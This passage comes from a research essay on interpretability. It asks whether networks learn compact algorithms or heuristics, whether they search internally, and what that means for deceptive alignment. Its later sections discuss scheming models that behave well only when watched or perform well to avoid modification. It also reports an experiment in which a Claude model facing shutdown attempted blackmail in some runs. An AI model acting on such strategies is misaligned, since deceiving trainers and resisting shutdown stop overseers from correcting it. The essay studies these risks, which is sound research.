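- They grouped test questions by when the answers became consistently correct, and looked mainly at questions that the model eventually answered correctly. A sharp rise within each group is therefore partly a result of the grouping.
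- The correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.
- Similar routes show that texts share experts, but the experts could contain compact algorithms or collections of rules.

To show that a compact algorithm replaces memorized cases, researchers would have to trace one circuit through a model's training checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

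### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers is closer to the small experiments, because a program can reward only correct answers. Most studies of its internal effects find that it adjusts mechanisms the model already has. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training noticeably changed only 5–30% of the weights, across ten models and seven algorithms. But the changes were spread over nearly all weight matrices, so they don't point to a small new circuit.

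Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features in a model with 1.5 billion weights as it learned to solve mathematics problems. About ten features changed substantially, and most of them were for formatting, such as breaks between steps. When the researchers strengthened these features in the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share of answers that were correct regardless of format changed much less. Their claim that strengthening the features recovers about 80% of the gain therefore mainly concerns formatting.

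Longer training had a larger effect on the mathematics itself. After 2,000 more steps, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But in a related model, all 29 problems that changed from wrong to right were ones the original model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, so training may have made existing solutions more reliable without creating new ones.

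Studies of attention heads also find that reinforcement learning largely works through parts the model already has. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning adds far fewer heads to a model's reasoning circuits than training on worked examples does. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines models that skip their visible reasoning when the prompt contains an empty reasoning block. Only five to seven heads in each model gave this block at least 10% of their attention. When the researchers patched single heads between the original and trained models, the largest effects came from heads that already attended strongly to the block.

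In contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports broader use of the network. Zhang, Hao and colleagues estimated the importance of each connection between components in four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights. In the longest excerpts from one set of mathematics problems, the average importance rose by 7% in one pair and 13% in another, and the pattern of active connections varied more between problems. If the models had converged on one compact procedure, we might expect less variation. But the estimates come from gradients, not from removing connections, and they don't show what the connections compute.

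#### Tic-tac-toe and rewriting rules

Artificial tasks make it easier to tell whether a model has learned a general procedure. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach three small language models tic-tac-toe. The trained models chose the best move in 27–76% of positions, while the original models did so in at most 8%, even when forced to use the right answer format.

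Inside the best model, boards at different stages of the game became much easier to tell apart. At one layer, the researchers' separation score for game stage rose from 274 to 2,330. The score for strategic situations, such as having to block a win, rose only from 82 to 194, and the score for symmetry fell from 26 to 12. The model chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only 57% of the time.

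Nagar and Tan conclude that training mostly strengthened the use of information already visible in the prompt. Their measure captures only the main axis of a simplified map of the activations, so a strategic feature elsewhere could still influence the moves. Failing to choose matching moves on symmetric boards isn't always a mistake, because several moves can be equally good. The results are good evidence that the model lacks a procedure that treats symmetric boards alike, but weaker evidence that it lacks any general procedure.

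The best evidence for new procedures comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They first trained a network to rewrite strings one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a string to the right final symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the network needed shortcuts. For example, the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a" combine into "bae becomes a".

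Valid shortcuts of this kind began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single rules at about 12,500. The network increasingly reused shortcuts it had found. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. A language model with 4 billion weights showed a similar effect when simplifying logical circuits, and its shortcuts also worked with new variables.

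This shows that reinforcement learning can combine simple steps into procedures that the original model almost never produces. But a growing stock of shortcuts, each for a particular pattern, resembles a patchwork as much as a compact algorithm. The researchers also examined the written steps, not the circuits that produced them. Both the length limit and the demand for right answers created the pressure to find shortcuts, so exact rewards alone may not have the same effect.

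Most of these studies used models with 7 billion weights or fewer. They don't show what happens in much larger models after much longer reinforcement learning.

### How researchers choose their cases

Counting the published case studies that found compact algorithms would be a misleading way around these uncertainties, because researchers often choose tasks whose solution they already know and are more likely to publish when they manage to decode a mechanism.

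Suppose a model has 1,000 behaviours, of which 100 use compact algorithms and 900 use patchworks. If researchers decode and publish half of the compact algorithms but only 5% of the patchworks, the literature will contain 50 compact algorithms and 45 patchworks. Compact algorithms would then make up 53% of the published cases but only 10% of the behaviours. The numbers are invented, but published cases will overrepresent compact algorithms whenever these are easier to decode than patchworks.

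Researchers can also bias the result the other way by splitting a single mechanism into too many pieces, as nearly happened with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A fair test therefore has to apply both kinds of description to every case.

Random sampling would correct for the choice of tasks. Michaud and colleagues' method is a possible starting point because it finds groups of related predictions without a researcher naming the task first. However, they used only tokens that their smallest model already predicted almost perfectly, which are probably the cases where a clean mechanism is most likely. A better sample would work as follows:

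1. Draw tokens at random from the text a model processes, including tokens it predicts badly. Give more weight to those where the model does much better than a simple baseline, such as word frequency, since there it must have learned something.
2. Group the tokens by the components they depend on, and choose groups by lot.
3. Fix the tests and the time allowed for each group in advance. Measure how much of the behaviour a short formula explains and how much a list of rules explains.
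4. Publish every result, including the groups that nobody could decode.

With 100 randomly chosen groups, the estimated share of compact algorithms would have a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, not counting classification errors. Researchers would need separate samples for common behaviours, rare behaviours and tasks trained with reinforcement learning, because the training conditions differ. Choosing only tasks that models do well, as Gurnee and colleagues recommend, would bias the estimate. The main obstacle is labour. Decoding even one behaviour can take a team months, so a sample of 100 would need much more automated methods.

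## Search and planning inside trained networks

None of the compact algorithms described so far searches through options and selects by an objective, as an internal optimizer would. Some trained networks do plan several steps ahead, but planning in one game is a long way from general-purpose optimization. The possibilities form a scale, and each needs different evidence:

| What the network contains | Example | Evidence needed |
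|---|---|---|
| A fixed computation for one task | Adding with the clock algorithm | A formula can replace the mechanism without changing the answers |
| A module that several tasks share | The neurons that Llama uses for both sums and calendar questions | Damaging the module impairs all the tasks, and activations copied from one task work in another |
| Search within one domain | A planner that compares lines of play in chess | The network forms several candidates and rejects some, and interventions on them change its choice |
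| Search over any domain toward a represented objective | A planner that handles both chess positions and travel budgets | The same components search in unrelated domains, and replacing the objective redirects them in each |

A network can represent a plan without having searched for it. For example, a chess network that has memorized a three-move trick might represent all three moves as soon as it recognizes the position. To show that a network searches, researchers also need to find the alternatives it considered and rejected. A network can also reach a goal reliably without storing that goal. The best test for a stored goal is to change the supposed objective and see whether the network competently pursues the new one.

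### Plans on a Sokoban board

The best evidence for search within one domain comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks studied have three layers, each keeping 32 numbers for every square and updating them three times before each move. They learned by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of what a push would do.

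In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than probes given only the board, and their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious but impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, its plans kept improving.

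To test whether these plans control behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and marked only the first step of the long one. The agent then walked the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer, and pushed a box along it in 56–81%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 28–34% and 4–32%. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself, so the probes had probably found something it uses to plan.

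In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network's plan predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in the weights. The network keeps 96 numbers for every square, which they call channels, and 59 of these hold paths. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means the agent plans to push a box on that square to the right.

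Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and the target is the fifth, so the plan needs "right" on squares 1 to 4. In simplified form, the network builds the plan as follows:

1. It activates "right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, next to the target.
2. Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, extend the path forward from the box to square 2 and backward from the target to square 3. The two segments now meet.
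3. If a segment runs into a wall, a negative value appears there. The same kernels spread it back along the segment and erase the path.
4. If two paths for the same box remain, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Interventions support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier updates lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% when the researchers did the same to the 37 other channels, and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both paths stayed active. They also found the kernels and the competition between paths in four more networks with different random seeds.

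The network searches in a fairly strict sense, because it builds alternatives, discards those that fail and selects among the rest. The algorithm is also fairly compact, since the same kernels apply at every square. Although trained only on 10 × 10 boards, the network solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the kernels by 1.4, which stabilised longer paths. The account is still incomplete, because 21 channels have no clear meaning and some may contribute separate heuristics.

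Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that its path activations work somewhat like a learned measure of value. The evidence that the network represents an objective is weaker than the evidence that it searches. Training penalized each step by 0.1 points, but the activations do not reflect a path's length. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. Its goal seems to lie mostly in the fixed weights that start paths at boxes and targets. Interventions can change the route, but the researchers did not identify a separate goal that one could replace to make the same planner do something else, such as clearing boxes off the targets.

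### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network by itself, which proposes a move in a single pass. They chose tactical puzzles with one best line of play, where the right move is hard to find without considering later ones. Then they patched activations one square at a time. Patching the squares where later moves in the line would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice of immediate move. Experiments that removed attention heads also pointed to look-ahead.

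The network therefore uses information about future moves, but this does not show that it searches. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, did not test whether the network compares several lines, and could not describe the exact algorithm. They also chose positions that favour look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network relies on it in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, although this varies greatly between positions. If the network also selects the better sequence, it searches. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles whose solution the network "forgets" and concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead. A single chess network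 may therefore contain both a planning mechanism and simpler preferences that compete with it.

The chess evidence concerns moves and does not identify the objective that makes the network choose one line of play over another. The experiments do not yet show whether an intervention could make the network look ahead for a different goal, such as the fastest way to lose.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

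Language models write one token at a time, but Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses the rhyme for the second line of a couplet before it starts writing that line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that when Lindsey's team suppressed the features for "rabbit", the new line ended in "a powerful habit".

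*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to write a context that the word fits into (backward planning). The second condition excludes cases where the model represents a later word but doesn't use it to choose the words before it. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it doesn't need the answer to write "is".

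The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Removing the features for the planned word made correct choices of "an" less likely. Strengthening these features fivefold corrected many errors, even in the mid-sized models. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the planned word seems to act mainly through an intermediate step that selects the article.

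Couplets were harder. Given 985 first lines, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but the planned word seldom affected the words before it.

Other studies of open models disagree about how common rhyme planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of both forward and backward planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found none in small models. The researchers used features to intervene at the line break before the second line, where a plan should already exist. Across 8,640 generated lines, these interventions never changed the rhyme, but the same interventions worked when applied as the model wrote the rhyming word. A further test without features, run in case the features had missed the plan, also found nothing at the line break.

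Model size may explain part of the difference, since the largest model in the negative study seems to have had about 2.6 billion weights, but it can't explain all of it because the two studies' size ranges overlap. The studies also define a plan differently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) proposes a strict test that counts a position as a causally active planning site only if replacing its activations with those from a couplet with another rhyme redirects the ending. Reading the rhyme from the activations is much easier than passing this test.

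Rhyme may also be an unusually favourable case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small models for similar planning sites in the domains of code and cooking, but only rhyme had features distinct enough for the method to work. Models may plan in the other domains in a form the method cannot detect.

In all these cases, the planned word is a distinct target that can be identified and replaced. But the experiments do not show that the model compares several possible endings and chooses the best one. The model could still use "habit" when "rabbit" was removed, but it may have done so either by comparing options or by simply falling back on a second choice.

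### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent, the optimization method used to train networks, on those examples.

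Their construction uses linear regression. The prompt contains N pairs of an input x_i and an output y_i, followed by a new input x_q. The task is to find weights w that minimise the squared error

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · x_i − y_i)².

One step of gradient descent from w = 0, with step size η, gives w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for the new input is then

w · x_q = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x_q).

An attention head without a softmax computes this kind of sum. If the new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys and their outputs are the values, the head multiplies each y_i by the dot product of x_i and x_q and adds the results. A single layer can therefore perform one step, and more layers can perform more steps.

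The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), for example, follow the rule y = 3x. With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2)/2 = 0.75, so the prediction for x = 4 is 3 instead of 12. The second step raises w to 1.31. Each further step moves w a quarter of the remaining distance to 3.

The researchers report that small transformers trained on such problems learn this construction. They connect this result to mesa-optimization because the trained network appears to minimise a loss of its own, which it builds from the prompt. A follow-up paper was titled *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023).

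The exact method is in dispute even for linear regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. In the example, the curvature is 2.5, and dividing the gradient by it would take w from 0 to 3 in one step. The one-layer formula can also be read more simply as a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Several descriptions can be correct, as with the two versions of Euclid's method.

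Extending this finding from these networks to pretrained language models is a much larger step. The small networks were trained almost entirely on regression problems, while a language model learns from text and uses softmax attention. The existence of weights that perform gradient descent doesn't show that training on text produces them. The construction also gives the same answer regardless of the order of the examples, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer.

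Even if the claim held for language models, the optimizer would be narrow. New examples change which w is best, but squared error is built into the fixed attention formula as the measure of "best", so the network has no separate objective to edit. The optimizer also adjusts a prediction rather than choosing actions, so Taufeeque and colleagues do not consider it agentic.

### A shared workspace

The best evidence for general-purpose mechanisms in language models concerns how they share information internally. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models. They borrowed the term "global workspace" from neuroscience, where it means a limited store of information that many specialised processes can use.

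To find such a store, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 texts gives the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Together, J_ℓ and the unembedding matrix assign each word in the vocabulary a direction at layer ℓ. Moving the activations along a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to produce that word now or later. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are active beyond chance, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers call this part of the activations the J-space.

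They then replaced one concept with another, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, these replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked well for countries and poorly for number words.

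The workspace also gives a clearer example of backward planning than the Qwen models do. Sonnet 4.5 completed one couplet with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the couplet ended in "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

Many computations bypass the workspace. For example, a model can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. When asked for the line's length, it represents the number there, and swapping that number for another changes its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap doesn't change where it breaks lines. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected simple classification or finding an answer in a passage.

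These results are good evidence that many circuits can read a shared format, which makes the workspace the broadest reused module found so far. However, exchanges failed in most trials at ordinary strength, and the method covers only concepts whose name is a single token. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, see close parallels with the brain but note that the model largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains a thought in the brain. In the same collection, Neel Nanda replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

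A shared store can supply information for decisions without being an optimizer. In one experiment from the workspace study, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice depending on whether the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad", and swapping the two strategies in the J-space reversed its choice. In another, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that faced shutdown and could blackmail an executive. It never did so in 180 runs, but attempted it in 13 after the researchers removed directions for recognising the scenario as fictional. Both interventions changed information that the model used to decide, but neither shows that it searched over possible actions or ranked them by an objective.

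### Where the cases fall

| Case | Place on the scale | Is an objective represented? | Can an intervention change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban networks | Search within one domain | Partly, through target positions and path activations | Interventions change the route, but the goal seems fixed in the weights |
| Leela | Look-ahead, and probably some search within one domain | Unknown | Unknown |
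| Rhyme planning in Claude models | Planning in one domain, without clear evidence of search | Yes, as a planned word | Yes, and the line can change to fit |
| In-context linear regression | Optimization within one domain, in small networks trained for it | Only implicitly, in the attention formula | Not separately from the method |
| Workspace in Claude models | A module that many tasks share | Strategies, but no general objective | Exchanging strategies changed a choice |

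No case reaches the last step of the scale, which is search over any domain toward a represented objective. A general-purpose optimizer would need a search procedure, a goal that one could replace, and search components that work in unrelated domains. The Sokoban networks have a search procedure, but researchers haven't found a replaceable goal in them. Claude's rhyme planning does have a replaceable target, though no one has shown that it involves search.

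The methods used so far might also miss a planner that works in any domain, because researchers would not know in advance what its candidates or its objective look like. By contrast, Bush and colleagues knew which facts about a Sokoban board a plan should contain, the chess study relied on puzzles with a known best line, and the rhyme study relied on words with a known sound.

A language model could also do much of its search in writing. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes down its reasoning can propose an option, reject it and try another for as long as it has room to write. The workspace study found that removing J-space directions hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. A model might therefore behave like a general-purpose optimizer even if no single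 pass contains one. The candidates, and perhaps the objective, would then be in text that people can read.

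## What compact algorithms imply for deceptive alignment

One common argument that deceptive alignment is unlikely has three steps:

1. Trained networks are patchworks of heuristics.
2. Deceptive alignment needs a unified internal optimizer with a lasting goal.
3. Training is therefore unlikely to produce deceptive alignment by default.

Compact algorithms in trained neural networks count against the view that these networks are patchworks of heuristics. How much this matters for deceptive alignment depends on whether a model's goals are also compact and whether deception needs a unified optimizer.

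### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that a model learns "contextually-activated heuristics", and that people may then choose to describe the result as pursuing a goal. They reject the idea that the model contains a goal that explains its behaviour. They also don't expect training to produce a general engine that could pursue any goal put into it, because such an engine would have to store information that is useless for its current task and give up shortcuts that suit that task.

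Shard theory, which Pope helped to develop, explains how the heuristics might form. When a model receives a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it, mainly for similar situations. Over time this produces many "shards", each influencing decisions in certain contexts. Such a model can still plan, since several shards can direct the same planner, but its choices need not all serve a single objective.

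Belrose and Pope also argue that a real internal objective wouldn't necessarily lead to scheming, Carlsmith's term for deceptive alignment aimed at gaining power. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough proposals, they expect it to pick plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because training on past operations wouldn't lead the classifier to give that plan an extreme score.

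The example shows that search alone is not enough for scheming. But the planner in the example uses a crude measure of success. A system that could accurately predict the consequences of unusual plans might well find that blackmail works.

### Search as a compressed policy

The opposing argument starts from the premise that training favours short, general procedures, which grokking also suggests. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a list of every turn through a long maze is longer than a procedure for solving any maze. If training favours short descriptions, a network might learn to search even when trained on only one maze.

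They also expect search to be more useful when situations vary. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation, and divide the rest among heuristics for particular situations. Each situation then gets

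(P − f(x)) / N + x.

With the invented values P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best division changes as follows:

| Situations | Bits per situation with heuristics only | Best division: bits from heuristics | Best division: bits from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 97.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 31.6 |

This model exaggerates the advantage of search because it assumes that no heuristic helps in more than one situation. But the arithmetic neurons in Llama models each help with many problems. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with questionable assumptions.

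They also describe pressures against search. Limits on computing time favour heuristics worked out during training. Gradient descent has to reach a search procedure through small improvements, but the procedure may not help until much of it is in place. Training has produced circuits whose parts are useless on their own, and even a planner for Sokoban, but neither result shows how easily training could produce a general planner.

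The argument also applies only to tasks where searching is simpler than the alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues note, for example, that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

### Compact skills and patchwork motives

The modular addition results refute the claim that trained networks are always patchworks. But the argument against deceptive alignment can still rest on the narrower claim that a model's goals and motives are patchworks. The best evidence for compact algorithms concerns skills such as addition, where every question has one right answer, and there is no comparable evidence about goals and motives.

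A single model can contain both compact and patchwork mechanisms, as Llama's answers to calendar questions suggest. A compact planner could likewise serve many separate motives. Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes people in roughly these terms. They can reason about almost any task they are given, but may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar.

Belrose and Pope's own argument also relies on training favoring general solutions. The counting argument holds that training will probably produce a schemer, because many goals would motivate scheming and only a few would make a model perform well honestly. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, networks should never generalize. In an experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most other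 problems wrong, yet trained networks do generalize.

This is a good objection to counting all functions equally, but a reply under their essay points out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights. If we count settings instead, we should expect networks to generalize. Whether we should also expect them to scheme then depends on whether deceptive goals are simpler than honest ones.

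### Simple goals, deceptive and honest

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares three kinds of model that all perform perfectly in training. The first has the intended goal built in. The second aims to find out what its trainers want and do it. The third has some other lasting goal and performs well only to avoid being modified. In his simplified picture, all three need the same knowledge of the world and the same planning ability, so they differ only in their goals. He argues that an honest model's goal becomes more complex as the intended task does, while a deceptive model can have the simplest lasting goal available.

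In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would save very few weights. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a deceptive model also has to understand honesty to fake it. The honest and deceptive models differ only in which concept guides their behaviour. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, so at one weight per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 weights.

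A deceptive model also has to work out how to appear honest and when to stop. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. Hubinger agrees that deception takes more computation, but he doesn't expect that to prevent deception, because he thinks models trained to use as little computation as possible generalize badly.

The argument from simplicity also implies, oddly, that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest lasting goal, training would tend to produce models with that goal, even if hydrogen played no part in their training. Carlsmith doubts this. Hubinger makes an exception for simple training objectives such as predicting text, where the intended goal may be about as simple as any alternative. A preference for compact solutions could therefore favour an honest goal as easily as a deceptive one.

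It's also unclear which kind of simplicity matters. A goal could be simple to write as a program without being easy for a network to learn.

### The path training takes

Hubinger cites grokking as evidence that training converges on the same simple solution regardless of what happens along the way. The sorting networks did not converge like this: they performed equally well in training, but whether they could handle longer lists depended on their starting weights. An honest model and a deceptive one would also look the same in training and differ later.

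Hubinger also considers the possibility that the path training takes affects the result. A model might first learn rough stand-ins for what its trainers reward, such as collecting gold coins, and later learn that it is being trained. If training then made the model want coins in the distant future too, it would have a reason to perform well now to get more coins later. Hubinger thinks this change would be easy to make and would immediately improve performance.

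Carlsmith's distinction between clean and messy goals gives a reason for doubt. If a model's goals are mixed up with its skills and habits, training can't make one goal last longer without affecting the rest. It may have to change many heuristics together, and the intermediate versions may perform no better than before. The patchwork view therefore provides some reassurance here, even for a model with compact skills.

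### Deception without a unified optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. The model must understand that training selects it for a particular objective. It must also expect the threat of modification to end.

A simple example of deceptive alignment is a robot that trainers reward for reaching corner A, although its own goal is to reach corner B. Training can change the robot only after each of the first two of five rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of those rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three.

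The robot in this example has a single, explicit goal, but a less orderly system might make the same calculation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. People have many conflicting impulses and can still keep up a deception for years, so Carlsmith considers messy goals compatible with seeking power. This undermines the claim that deceptive alignment needs a unified optimizer.

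However, messiness could make deception harder. Carlsmith imagines two workers on a factory farm, one who loves the work itself and one who is an animal-rights advocate and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. The advocate will probably do the job less well because horror and pity distract him. If a model's values affect its skills similarly, pretending would reduce its performance, and training would tend to remove the pretence. Training might also keep changing the model's goals along with its skills, even if the model performed well.

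A schemer's good behaviour also has to depend on a calculation that behaving well is to its advantage, because fixed habits would continue after the threat of modification had gone. Carlsmith suggests that scheming may therefore require somewhat cleaner goals than ordinary helpfulness does. This is a weaker requirement than having a single optimizer, because many habits could depend on the same calculation without forming a well-organized system.

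Belrose and Pope give two more reasons to doubt that ordinary networks would learn this. They argue that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which makes long chains of reasoning difficult, and that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes. But a language model can write out a long chain of reasoning, and small cues can sharply change its behaviour. For example, certain symbols disrupted line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although this doesn't show that models can learn to switch their behaviour strategically.

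### What deceptive behaviour reveals

We can't tell from reports of deceptive behaviour which internal structure caused it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a maze-solving program that might use good heuristics or a systematic search. Similarly, a model that behaves well only when someone is watching might be protecting a lasting goal, might have learned a separate rule for each sign of being watched, or might be imitating a character from its training text.

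These explanations predict different behaviour in new situations. A model with separate rules should fail to notice unfamiliar signs of monitoring, while a model that reasons about monitoring could recognise them. Asking the model how it reached its answer is not a reliable way to distinguish the two, since Haiku described carrying the one when it had added by another method.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts researchers who attribute goals whenever this helps predict behaviour with those who look for distinct internal states. A patchwork that reliably deceives its trainers to gain power has that goal by the behavioural standard, and it could be just as dangerous even if it has no goal by the internal one. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also considers deceptive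 alignment unlikely, but the first property he says it requires is goal-directed behaviour, which a patchwork could in principle produce.

### Finding a deceptive mechanism

If deception depended on a compact mechanism, researchers might find it more easily than a patchwork of heuristics, because they could intervene in one place and should see the effect across many tasks. A patchwork is also harder to remove. Deceptive rules could overlap, as the arithmetic heuristics in language models do, so knocking out one type would leave much of the behaviour intact.

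Compact algorithms can still be hard to spot, and researchers have mostly found them when they knew what to look for. If Carlsmith's estimate is roughly right, the weights that make a goal deceptive could number in the dozens in a model with a trillion. Changing those weights should have a large effect on behaviour, so interventions are more promising than a search for unusual-looking weights.

Hubinger warns against training a model until a detector no longer finds deception, because the model may just learn to hide it better. He recommends examining models early in training, while they still have rough stand-ins for the intended goal and no reason to conceal them. This advice is most useful if the path of training matters, because early goals then influence later ones.

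### Findings that would change the odds

Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25%, while Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less. These figures are not directly comparable, because the estimate in *Scheming AIs* applies only to a somewhat better than human-level model that already pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. Someone who accepted the 25%, and thought that no other kind of model could scheme, would have to put the chance of such a model arising at only 0.4% to reach 0.1% overall. Belrose and Pope therefore need more than the patchwork view to support their figure, and they also reject the reasoning behind Carlsmith's estimate.

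People who expect patchworks would have more reason to worry about deceptive alignment if researchers found a lasting goal that guided a model's behaviour in unrelated tasks, especially if replacing the goal redirected its behaviour in all of them. A model whose good behaviour depended on an internal estimate of whether it was still in training would be more direct evidence. Researchers could test for this by changing the estimate and checking whether the model stopped behaving well across many tasks. If a model kept up a long deception even though it used a different rule for each task, people who expect patchworks would be right about how it works but would have underestimated the danger.

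People who expect deception should worry less if researchers trace a representative sample of a capable model's choices and find motives that apply only in narrow contexts and don't combine into long-term plans. They should also worry less if researchers find that training keeps changing a model's goals even when the model behaves well to protect them. The most reassuring compact algorithm would be a single mechanism for following the trainers' intentions that kept working in situations unlike any in training, including those where the model had good reason to believe nobody could correct it.
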